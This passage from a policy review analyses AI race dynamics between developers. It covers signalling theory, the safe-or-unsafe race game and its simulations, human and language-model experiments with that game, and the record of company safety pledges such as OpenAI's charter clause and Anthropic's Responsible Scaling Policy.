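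CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples include public commitments to test models (tying hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), long-term tools to account for the chips in data centres (installment costs) and investments in more interpretable models (reducible costs). These signals may not separate cautious developers from reckless ones. A commitment to test models ties a developer's hands only if someone would punish it for skipping the tests. Interpretability research might also improve a company's products, which would give a reckless developer reason to fund it too.

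In December 2017, Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults. Each read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and sent a signal with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated the chance that it would carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

| Signal | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
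| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low-cost signal was more credible than a free one only when the sender could get the cost back by keeping its word. Low costs did not help for the other three kinds, which fits Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. High-cost signals were clearly more credible than free ones for every kind except installment costs, where the difference could have been due to chance.

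Comparisons between the rows are less reliable. The signals in the first column all cost nothing, yet their ratings differ by more than a point, so the wording of the descriptions probably had a large effect. The raters were also members of the public judging threats between imaginary countries, and a company assessing a competitor's promise may reason differently. In Quek's earlier experiments, where people played a signalling game for real rewards, receivers were as likely to back down without a sunk cost signal as with one.

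### Signalling restraint

Patell and Guest reverse Fearon's game. Their leader is the United States, which may be about to gain overwhelming power from AI and wants to convince an adversary that it wouldn't use that power to threaten the adversary's survival. Only the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It sends a signal, and the adversary decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gains the power and decides whether to exploit it.

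To adapt this to developers, suppose that A is about to automate its research. B can start an all-out race now or hold back. Each would lose 10 in an early race. If B holds back, an aggressive A can exploit its lead to gain 50, and B would then lose 40. A restrained developer in A's position would gain nothing by exploiting its lead. Without a signal, B should hold back only if it thinks A is aggressive with a probability of at most 10/40, or 25%.

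A sunk cost can't distinguish a restrained developer from an aggressive one. A restrained developer would pay up to 10 to avoid the early race. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the same race and then gain 50 as well. It will therefore copy any payment a restrained developer would make. Installment costs also fail, because A pays them whether or not it exploits its lead.

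This result is bleaker than the delay example because Patell and Guest assume that a signal costs both types the same. The aggressive type would accept up to six times the cost that the other type would, so a sunk cost could separate them if it were more than six times as high for the aggressive type.

Tying hands, by contrast, can work without revealing A's type. If A promises not to exploit its lead and would face a penalty of at least 50 for doing so, even an aggressive A has nothing to gain from breaking the promise. Both types make the promise and keep it, so B doesn't need to know which type it faces. The promise reveals A's type only if the penalty is at least 60 and an aggressive A expects to lose at least 10 by leaving its lead unused, perhaps because B might overtake it. An aggressive A would then rather race immediately than make the promise.

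A reducible cost, such as a deposit that A recovers by keeping its word, also prevents exploitation if it is at least 50. It is riskier for A, because in this model A also loses the deposit if B races anyway. Patell and Guest nevertheless consider reducible costs among the more promising signals for states, because these costs don't depend on voters or other countries being willing to punish a broken promise.

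If A gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and cheat the next day. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The chips would act as a deposit that could last indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. A developer could make a similar arrangement with a data centre run by a neutral company.

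A signal can also fail because the leader changes. Patell and Guest calculate that the adversary should hold back only if the chance of a restrained leader becoming aggressive after gaining power is no more than the losses from war divided by the losses the adversary would suffer if exploited. In the developer example, this threshold is again 25%. It applies only if the penalty is too small to deter a leader that has become aggressive. A company might change in this way after appointing a new chief executive or under pressure from investors, so a fine that binds the company is safer than a promise that depends on one person's character.

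Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make exploitation impossible instead of expensive. For example, AI systems might refuse to help attack another country. That country would have to verify that the known systems had this restriction, that there were no secret systems, and that none of the known systems would help build an unrestricted successor. Developers might use locks on chips to prevent large training runs during a slowdown, but the flexible hardware controls that Patell and Guest discuss could still take several years to develop.

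They are more hopeful when the adversary, B, is uncertain whether the leader, A, will gain overwhelming power. Suppose B thinks A has a 60% chance of gaining a decisive lead and, if it does, a 50% chance of exploiting it. The overall chance of exploitation is 30%, so B races. A signal that reduced the 50% to 40% would lower the overall chance to 24%, just enough for B to hold back. Several imperfect measures could therefore succeed together even if none would convince B that A was harmless.

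### When the leader is a company

Patell and Guest doubt that reputational damage would restrain an overwhelmingly powerful state. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and other countries might no longer be able to retaliate. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking a reassurance than for abandoning a threat, or didn't punish them at all for breaking a reassurance.

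A company usually remains subject to courts, regulators and customers after it takes the lead, so it is easier to arrange a penalty larger than its gain from cheating. Its lead may also be smaller than the one Patell and Guest imagine for the United States, which would reduce that gain and the penalty needed. But investors, like voters, might reward a broken promise. A company with AI powerful enough to defy its government could ignore the penalty, and windfall clauses have the same weakness.

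The model's types also need redefining for companies. A restrained state in this model gains nothing by taking advantage of its adversary, but almost any company would gain by taking a rival's customers. Even a cautious developer may therefore need a penalty to hold it to a slowdown. A rival company that doesn't trust the leader would probably speed up its own research or complain to a regulator rather than attack.

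### Warnings as signals

Developers can also try to slow rivals by sharing evidence of danger. But the evidence may suit the sender, whether it is a leader protecting its position or a laggard that needs time. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that AI companies have warned for years that their technology could become extremely dangerous, even as their business has grown enormously. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had met its goal of creating an "automated research intern" and raised serious unresolved questions about the safety of AI that helps build its successors. Two days later, it revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. A rival could reasonably have taken the first announcement as a warning, an advertisement or both.

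*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) analyses this problem for two competing developers. Each has a private system for detecting danger, and decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

The model's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its earlier state after conditions have changed. Because the developers fear losing their position in the race, they wait for too high a level of risk before acting. Suppose each would start the safety project at a 20% risk of disaster if it had no rival, but waits for 50% in a race. Evidence could then fully convince both developers that the risk is 40% without changing what either does.

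Governments can reason in the same way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Axios, said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Stronger evidence of danger wouldn't address that objection unless it also changed what he expects China to do.

The model's second result is that a developer that shares only its most alarming evidence, to make a warning seem more severe, can undermine trust in everything it shares. For example, suppose that a test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones, and that B initially thinks a system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If A runs one test and always shares the result, an alarm should raise B's estimate of the chance of danger from 50% to 80%. If A instead runs five independent tests and shares a single alarm whenever there are any,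 B would see an alarm 67% of the time even if the system were safe. The alarm should then raise B's estimate only to 60%. Even if A really ran only one test, its alarm will be less convincing if B can't rule out that A ran four others and withheld the results.

Agreeing in advance to share every test result would help. The model also implies that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. This is a serious limitation, since the leader may discover a new danger before anyone else has a system capable of showing it. Waiting for rivals to catch up would make the warning more believable, but it would also bring the developers closer in capability, which makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong's model. An outside evaluator with access to the leader's system could check the evidence sooner.

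A small disaster would be harder to dismiss as exaggeration, and many people expect such a "warning shot" to prompt cooperation. Tan is sceptical, because in the "suicide region" a worse disaster doesn't weaken the incentive to deploy first, and strengthens it if each side thinks its own system is safer. A warning shot would therefore help only if it led the sides or their regulators to change the payoffs, for instance through liability.

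Tan's argument is about how bad a disaster would be. Evidence that a disaster is more likely would reduce the incentive to deploy first even without new laws, because the prize depends on a safe deployment. With the payoffs in the earlier example, raising the risk from 40% to 60% cuts the advantage of going first from 50 to 30. The advantage disappears only at 90%, so a warning would have to be extremely alarming to stop the race this way.

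### Customers and the public

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) considers the ways developers show each other, users, regulators and the public that their work is good for society. These include ethics principles, independent audits, scores on measures of fairness, and actions that a company never intended as signals. Rosenstock argues that a statement of good intentions is a signal only if companies with one reliably behave better than companies without.

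A signal can acquire a meaning without anyone planning it. In Rosenstock's simplest model, one player sees how a coin landed and sends one of two initially meaningless messages to a second player, who guesses heads or tails. If both players earn a reward for each correct guess, they can settle on a shared code through trial and error. Customers might similarly learn to treat an audit as a sign of safety if audited products keep proving safer.

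Suppose passing an audit costs a safe developer 5 and an unsafe one 25, while an audited product earns an extra 15. Only the safe developer will get audited. But if the unsafe developer learns to prepare for the particular tests and can pass for 10, it will get audited too. Customers who discover this will stop paying extra, and the safe developer will have less reason to get audited. Rosenstock calls this problem gamification. Making the audit more demanding might restore the difference in cost, but no developer would get an audit that costs even a safe one more than 15.

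Learning also requires feedback. In Spence's model, employers eventually find out how productive their workers are, and customers may likewise notice when a chatbot gives bad advice. But customers can't learn from experience which developer is most likely to cause a catastrophe that has never happened. Market signals may therefore work better for everyday faults than for the dangers that motivate proposals to slow AI development.

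Rosenstock notes that the same signal can mean different things to different audiences. A delayed release might reassure a regulator, worry investors and suggest to a rival that it is a good time to attract customers. A signal can also mislead without deliberate deception, because its meaning depends partly on how the audience interprets it.

CSET, whose case studies include the release of large language models, similarly warns that companies may judge the costs of a signal differently from governments, or from companies in other countries and industries, so an observer may not recognise a real sacrifice. A signal can also do its sender more harm than intended. For example, American statements about democratic AI could alienate partners that don't share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

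Sending several signals can help if they agree, as when a government supports a company's message, but contradictory signals cause confusion. CSET recommends that policymakers use tabletop exercises, which simulate crises, to practise interpreting signals with allies and competitors. It also warns that the openness needed for a clear signal can conflict with privacy and security. A developer may therefore be unable to safely reveal the evidence that would convince its rivals.

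## Simulations and experiments with an AI race game

The models described so far calculate what rational developers would do. Other researchers have simulated players who copy whatever has worked for others, or have observed how people and language models behave in a race. Most of this work uses a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) introduced in *To regulate or not*.

### The safe-or-unsafe game

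Two developers race to complete a fixed number of steps. In each round, a developer plays either SAFE, which moves it forward one step, or UNSAFE, which skips precautions and moves it forward 1.5 steps. Both also sell products in a market worth 4 per round, which they share in proportion to their speed. Playing SAFE costs 1.

If A plays safe and B plays unsafe, A gets 4 × 1/2.5 = 1.6 from the market and pays 1, which leaves 0.6. B gets 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 and pays nothing. The payoffs for one round, with A's first, are:

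| | B plays safe | B plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A plays unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Within a round, a developer earns more by playing unsafe, whatever its rival does. But unsafe play risks a setback that destroys everything the developer has earned. If always playing unsafe carries a risk of *R*, playing unsafe half the time carries a risk of *R*/2. The setback harms only the developer that took the risk, unlike the shared hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Han and colleagues find that sharing the damage among the racers does not change their results for short races.

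The first developer to finish wins a prize, and developers that tie split it. In a typical short race, the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 steps, so winning matters far more than the market does. A developer that plays the same way throughout gets these average payoffs per round:

| | B always plays safe | B always plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A always plays safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **A always plays unsafe** | 152.4 × (1 − *R*) | 77 × (1 − *R*) |

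Two safe developers, for example, finish together after 100 rounds. Each gets half the prize, or 50 per round, plus 1 from the market.

Depending on *R*, this is either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Once *R* passes 34%, both developers do better if both play safe than if both play unsafe. Between 34% and about 67%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer would still gain by playing unsafe against a safe rival. Above that, it is an assurance game, and a developer should play safe only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. That likelihood must be at least 81% when *R* is 70%, but only 17% when *R* is 90%.

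### When unsafe play spreads

The simulated players do not work any of this out. A typical simulation has a population of 100 players, each with a fixed strategy, who race against one another in pairs. From time to time, one player compares its average payoff *f* with another player's payoff *g* and switches to the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*g* − *f*))),

where *β* measures how strongly payoffs guide imitation. With *β* at 0.1, a player copies someone who earns 10 more 73% of the time, and someone who earns 10 less 27% of the time. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random. The researchers then calculate how much of the time each strategy dominates the population.

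This method, evolutionary game theory, can show which habits would spread in an industry where companies copy successful competitors. It fits AI developers only loosely, because there are few of them and they may not see many races finish before the decisive one.

In a short race, safe play tends to take over if it earns more than unsafe play against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. With the payoffs above, that requires *R* to exceed about 78%. When *R* is between 34% and 78%, unsafe play takes over even though everyone would earn more if all were safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. When the prize is large, the zone runs from 1 − 1/*s* to 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. If unsafe development were twice as fast, the zone would run from 50% to 83%.

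Below the dilemma zone, unsafe play spreads and also earns the players the most, so the researchers advise against regulating it. That advice depends on counting only the players' own earnings. It leaves out any injury a setback causes to customers or the public, so the result is not a good reason to leave developers of dangerous systems unregulated.

One of the simulated strategies starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. Such tit-for-tat strategies often sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but this one does little in a short race, where a monitoring lag of one round is enough to make retaliation useless. An unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round, both then move at the same speed, and the rival wins the whole prize with its half-step lead.

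In a race of a million steps, the prize adds almost nothing to the average payoff per round, so losing half a step hardly matters. Safe and tit-for-tat players then do much better, and can even take over when the risk is low enough that all players would earn more by being unsafe. This supports Askell and colleagues' warning that cooperation becomes harder as development approaches a single decisive round.

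Adding developers to a short race enlarges the dilemma zone until safe play no longer takes over at any level of risk. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe player, and that player wins.

### Sanctions and rewards

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds safe players that can change a rival's speed. A punisher slows a rival that has just played unsafe, and a rewarder speeds up one that has just played safe. Either action also slows the player that takes it. A company might slow a rival by reporting its misconduct or refusing to collaborate with it, and speed one up by sharing knowledge or staff.

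Punishment works best when it hurts the punisher little and slows the offender a lot, but it can work even when it hurts both equally. In the extreme case, where punishment stops both sides completely, an unsafe player earns nothing against a punisher, and punishers can displace unsafe players throughout the dilemma zone.

The simulated punisher carries out this threat automatically, but a real developer might prefer to let its rival win, as a government might in Gan's model of agreements. Punishment is also hard to sustain. Once unsafe players have disappeared, safe players who never punish do just as well as punishers, and as they become common, unsafe players can return.

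When punishment harms the target a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses unsafe play at low levels of risk, where players would earn more by playing unsafely. The researchers call this over-regulation. Rewards don't have this problem, but in most of the dilemma zone they reduce unsafe play no more than punishment does, and often less. Players who give rewards lose out to safe players who accept them but give none, and unsafe players then exploit those safe players.

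Rewards do better when they slow the helper considerably but speed up the rival even more. In one example, the helper gives up 1.5 steps per round and the rival gains 3. Rewarders then have the advantage over unsafe players whenever *R* is above 44%, while ordinary safe players need it to be above 78%. However, two rewarders who help each other each advance 2.5 steps per round, which is faster than an unsafe player. This kind of reward makes safe developers win by speeding them up, so it would not help anyone who wanted capabilities to advance more slowly.

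### Unequal networks

In these simulations, every player can race against every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead place players on networks where each races against and imitates only its neighbours. On a grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results barely change. On networks where a few hubs have very many links and most players have few, unsafe play becomes much less common in the dilemma zone of a short race.

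The hubs tend to play safe in short races, and others copy them. The researchers then force some of the best-connected players to play safe whatever happens. Forcing a small minority reduces unsafe play across the network, and forcing the hubs has the largest effect. In long races, one permanently safe player in the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, is usually enough to make everyone play safe, including in cases where players would earn more by taking risks.

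The effect depends on hubs earning more because they take part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each player's payoff by its number of neighbours, the results again resemble those for equal networks. The leading AI developers also look more like a small group in which everyone competes with everyone else than a network with hubs. The finding may apply better to the wider industry, where thousands of smaller companies could imitate a few large ones.

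### Voluntary commitments with penalties

Sanctioning all unsafe play works well only if the regulator knows how dangerous the technology is. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose a way round this. Before a race, each of two players can offer to commit to playing safe, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A player that commits and then plays unsafe faces a penalty, while one that declines can do as it likes. The simulation has five strategies:

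- Punishers commit, play safe if the rival also commits, and slow down a rival that cheats. If the rival declines, they play unsafe.
- Committers do the same but never punish.
- Cheats commit and then play unsafe.
- Refusers decline and play unsafe.
- Safe outsiders decline but play safe anyway.

Punishers and committers make a conditional pledge, which makes refusing unattractive. With *R* at 50%, an unsafe player would average 76.2 against a rival that always played safe. Against a punisher or committer, a refuser gets 38.5, because its rival races too. Two players who commit and keep their word get 51 each, minus any small deduction for making the commitment.

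If *R* is only 20%, two unsafe players get 61.6 each, so they have no reason to commit. Players therefore join the arrangement only when safety is worth more to them than speed, and nobody else has to estimate the risk for them. In the simulations, refusers dominate at low risk, punishers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe outsiders at higher risk. When players cannot decline to commit, effective sanctions suppress too much unsafe play at low risk, while ineffective ones allow too much of it in the dilemma zone.

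The penalty is essential, because with *R* at 50% an unpunished cheat would get 76.2 against a player that kept its word. In one version, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher wins the race. In another, punishing slows the punisher by a full step per round, so it stops while the cheat moves slowly on to the prize, and some cheats survive.

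An outside institution can remove this difficulty by imposing the penalty itself, but the penalty has to be severe enough. Cutting a cheat's speed by half a step, which only brings it down to the speed of a safe player, works less well than cutting it by a full step. Codes of conduct and other voluntary standards usually carry no such penalty.

The model makes commitments look easier than they would be in practice. Players always discover a rival's unsafe play after one round, whereas a company might hide it for months. The model also has only two players. With five developers, one developer's refusal could release the other four from a commitment that depended on everyone joining. Letting players refuse is harmless in the model because a player who refuses endangers only itself, but it would be a serious weakness if unsafe development could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

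Han and colleagues suggest that ordinary legal contracts could enforce these commitments, though proving a breach and complying with competition law could be difficult.

### How people play

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026, reports an experiment with human players. The experimenters recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round. Participants could see both players' past moves, progress and earnings.

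The winner received 100 points, worth £2. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 60% maximum, a player who won after playing unsafe in six of ten rounds had a 36% chance of losing everything.

If participants had had to choose one action for the whole race, the 10% group would have had only one equilibrium, in which both players chose the unsafe action. The other two groups would have been in an assurance game. But participants could switch actions during the race, and a player who acted unsafely once and safely after that would beat an always-safe rival by half a step, at little risk.

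Before collecting data, the experimenters registered two main predictions. They expected participants to play unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how people played. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants played unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% of the time in the 90% group.

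The experimenters added the 10% group after seeing the first results, so comparing it with the 60% group is weaker evidence than a preregistered comparison. Participants in the 10% group played unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time, but the groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe play is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for nationality, other traits and the influence paired players have on each other.

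The experiment's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the experimenters carried out after their predictions had failed:

- **The opponent's last move.** For participants who had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 83% higher if the opponent had just played unsafe. In another analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play, the increase was only about 33% and narrowly missed statistical significance.
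- **The first round.** Participants who opened with an unsafe move had about 34% higher odds of playing unsafe later. This link was no longer significant at the usual 5% level once the analysis included the opponent's moves and the players' positions.
- **Falling behind.** After a round in which both had played safe, each step a participant was behind went with about 34% higher odds of playing unsafe. This was barely significant, and not significant at all if the analysis left out the first-round choice. After a participant's own unsafe move, the pattern pointed slightly the other way.

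The effect in the paper's title is therefore the least secure of the three. The response to the opponent is better supported and fits earlier experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where many people also copy their opponent's last move. But the experimenters warn against reading these results as causal, because every move depends on the whole history of the race.

Players could lose at most a few pounds, so the experiment can't show how executives would behave with a company at stake. Because the risk is private, players can also avoid it in a way they could not avoid a shared catastrophe. When the maximum risk is 90%, the best response to an unsafe rival is to stay half a step behind and let the rival take the risk. Participants could not talk or make promises, binding or otherwise, so the experiment does not test the commitment model. The experimenters suggest adding commitments,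 monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to future versions.

### How language models play

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They tested seven models: OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite and 3.5 Flash Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows how often five of these models played unsafe, alongside the figures for people and the prediction of an evolutionary simulation in which payoffs strongly guide imitation.

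| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary simulation | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People, from the second round | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

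In the simulation, unsafe play almost vanishes at the highest risk, but more than half of people's choices at that risk level were unsafe. A version with much weaker imitation and more random choices matches people's behaviour better. The simulations are therefore more useful for showing which way an incentive shifts behaviour than for predicting how much unsafe play there will be.

Claude Opus 5's choices depended more on the level of risk than people's did. It played unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Over the first five rounds, averaged across the three risk levels, people played unsafe 56% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Claude Sonnet 5 22%.

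Individual people differed from each other far more than repeated runs of most models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns of moves and positions. People's races included all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two, both of which began with both players playing safe. GPT-5.4 nano came close to people's average rate of unsafe play, but about half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

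The players also differed in what they responded to. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the players was a better predictor for GPT-5 nano, and the level of risk was a better predictor for two of the Gemini models.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using the two OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, contrary to what the evolutionary simulations would suggest. GPT-5 nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. They ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of competition.

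Instructions had a much larger effect. Telling a model that it was playing a very risk-tolerant executive, rather than a very cautious one, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this on a separate, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters. The seven main models may have understood the game better, but Pham and colleagues treat all their results as exploratory. Language models' predictions of how rival companies would behave could vary greatly with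 the choice of model or a sentence of the prompt.

### Role-playing the race

Intelligence Rising, an older exercise, includes much of what the safe-or-unsafe game leaves out. Participants play governments and AI companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, that are trying to develop radically transformative AI. They can negotiate, spy on each other and go to war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three senior facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

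The companies usually ended up racing each other. They emphasised safety when speaking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally, as one would expect if their statements were cheap talk that governments could not check. Players usually cooperated only when a government made them, for example through a public-private partnership or nationalisation. Even after agreeing to slow down and concentrate on safety, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common.

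Theft of AI models or the methods behind them was among the most frequent events. This matters for agreements between companies because a developer that keeps its promise can still lose its lead to a thief. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so the prize did not always go to a single winner, unlike in the safe-or-unsafe game.

Races between the companies tended to become contests between national blocs, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. The facilitators came to believe that guaranteeing the autonomy of each government, democratic or not, was critical to success.

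These are the facilitators' impressions, set out with help from an independent interviewer, not results from a controlled comparison. The exercise also aims to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its rules and scenarios may make those risks more prominent. Players who broke an agreement risked losing only a game, so they may have been more tempted to deceive than executives who could lose a company and expected to face the same rivals, courts and regulators the following year.

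## The record of written safety pledges

Executives have more to lose than players in a game, but only if someone can hold them to their promises. Since 2018, AI developers have published promises about what they would do as their systems became more dangerous. How much a rival can rely on such a promise depends on who decides whether the company has kept it and what the company would lose by breaking it.

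### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI first published its charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details in each case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

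If rivals had believed this promise, it could have made a close race much safer. In Armstrong's model, a leader cuts its precautions only because a less careful laggard would otherwise overtake it. A leader that knew the laggard would step aside could choose complete safety and still win.

But OpenAI named no outside judge, so it alone would decide whether a rival shared its values, cared enough about safety and was close to success. If it wanted to keep racing, it could say the rival fell short on any of these points without openly breaking its word. It also set no penalty for breaking the promise. Making the promise required no sacrifice in 2018, when AGI seemed distant. Keeping it would require the greatest sacrifice once a rival was close to success, because OpenAI would then have to give up the largest prize in its industry.

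*Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure that would align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome. By April 2026 the promise was missing from OpenAI's stated principles. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This expectation does not oblige OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles changed, but he did not mention the old promise or explain its absence.

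Euronews (2026) connected the change to a post on Altman's personal blog that compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued that nobody should have the ring. That is a reason not to help any single project win, but it also suits a company that would rather keep competing. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by it.

### Commitments to governments

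In July 2023, seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust. Two months later, Anthropic (2023) wrote that these overlapped substantially with the measures it applied to its existing models. Those measures included publishing descriptions of each model's abilities and limits, banning the most harmful uses, and giving users a way to report dangerous outputs. Commitments like these can set a minimum standard, but if a company's current practices already meet them, making them reveals little about what it would sacrifice for safety.

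The commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. On its face, this was a promise to stop regardless of what rivals did. But each company could choose its own thresholds, and the commitments were voluntary, so a company that broke them might be embarrassed but would not be fined.

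### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic had already published such a framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. ARC Evals, the testing organisation later known as METR, advised on it. The policy sorts precautions into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. For example, a model that would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophic attack needs level 3 protections, including security strong enough that criminals are unlikely to be able to steal it.

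In its safety policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government. The promise did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one.

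This was an attempt at tying hands, but Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and some thresholds were hard to interpret. One depended on how many of a set of tasks a model could complete without human help, which IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* found difficult to translate into a level of risk to society. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also let the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve interim measures if the company could not put level 3 safeguards in place immediately. Anthropic still promised to pause the training of a comparable or stronger model until it had the necessary security, but expected that it would rarely need its harshest remedies, such as deleting a model.

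In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its own review had found several failures to meet the full letter of the policy during its first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and failed to design the tests in one domain to give the promised safety margin. It judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. Part of its remedy was to relax the rules. It lengthened the testing interval to six months and revised the policy to acknowledge that it could not yet calculate the margin with confidence. The lapses were small, and a less open company would have kept quiet about them, but Anthropic was judging its own conduct.

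In May 2025, Anthropic activated level 3 safeguards for the first time. That same month, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, a change it described as minor. The only insiders the earlier version had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The narrower standard may have been reasonable, but a promise is a weak commitment if the company can change it around the time it takes effect.

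In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) models two firms that each choose when to release an AI system. Waiting makes the system better and safer, but the firm that releases first gets more of the market. Suppose it gets 60%. If both firms wait until the date that maximises their combined profit, each gets half. A firm that releases just before that date gets 60% of almost the same total, which is 20% more than it would earn by waiting. A promise to wait therefore holds only if the penalty for breaking it is at least 20% of the earnings from waiting. If the first firm gets 90% of the market, the penalty has to be at least 80%. Qi finds that voluntary commitments can sustain a delay if they are public and rivals can detect a breach, but detection helps only if a penalty follows.

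California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. OpenAI has published a separate document on how it meets the California and European rules, and says that some of its internal safety practices go beyond what the law currently requires, so those practices remain voluntary.

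### Clauses about careless rivals

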